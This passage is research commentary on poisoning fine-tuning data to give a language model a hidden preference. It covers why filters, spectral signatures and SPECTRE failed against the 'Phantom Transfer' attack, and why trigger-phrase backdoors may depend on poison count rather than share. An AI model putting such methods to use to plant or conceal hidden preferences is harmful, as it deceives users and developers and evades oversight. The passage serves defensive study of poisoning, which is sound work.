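*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data meant to give a model a hidden preference. Filters that caught less subtle poisons did not stop this attack, and neither did spectral signatures or SPECTRE. However, the main datasets consisted entirely of poisons (ε = 1), so there was no clean majority to estimate from, and no robust estimator could have been expected to work. The spectral results therefore do not show how these filters would perform against the same poisons in mostly clean data.

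When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's strength depended on the poisoned examples' share of the data, not their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from what the clean data contain. Clean answers to ordinary prompts can counteract a preference that poisoned examples teach across similar prompts, but clean text without the trigger phrase doesn't counteract what the model learned to produce after that phrase.
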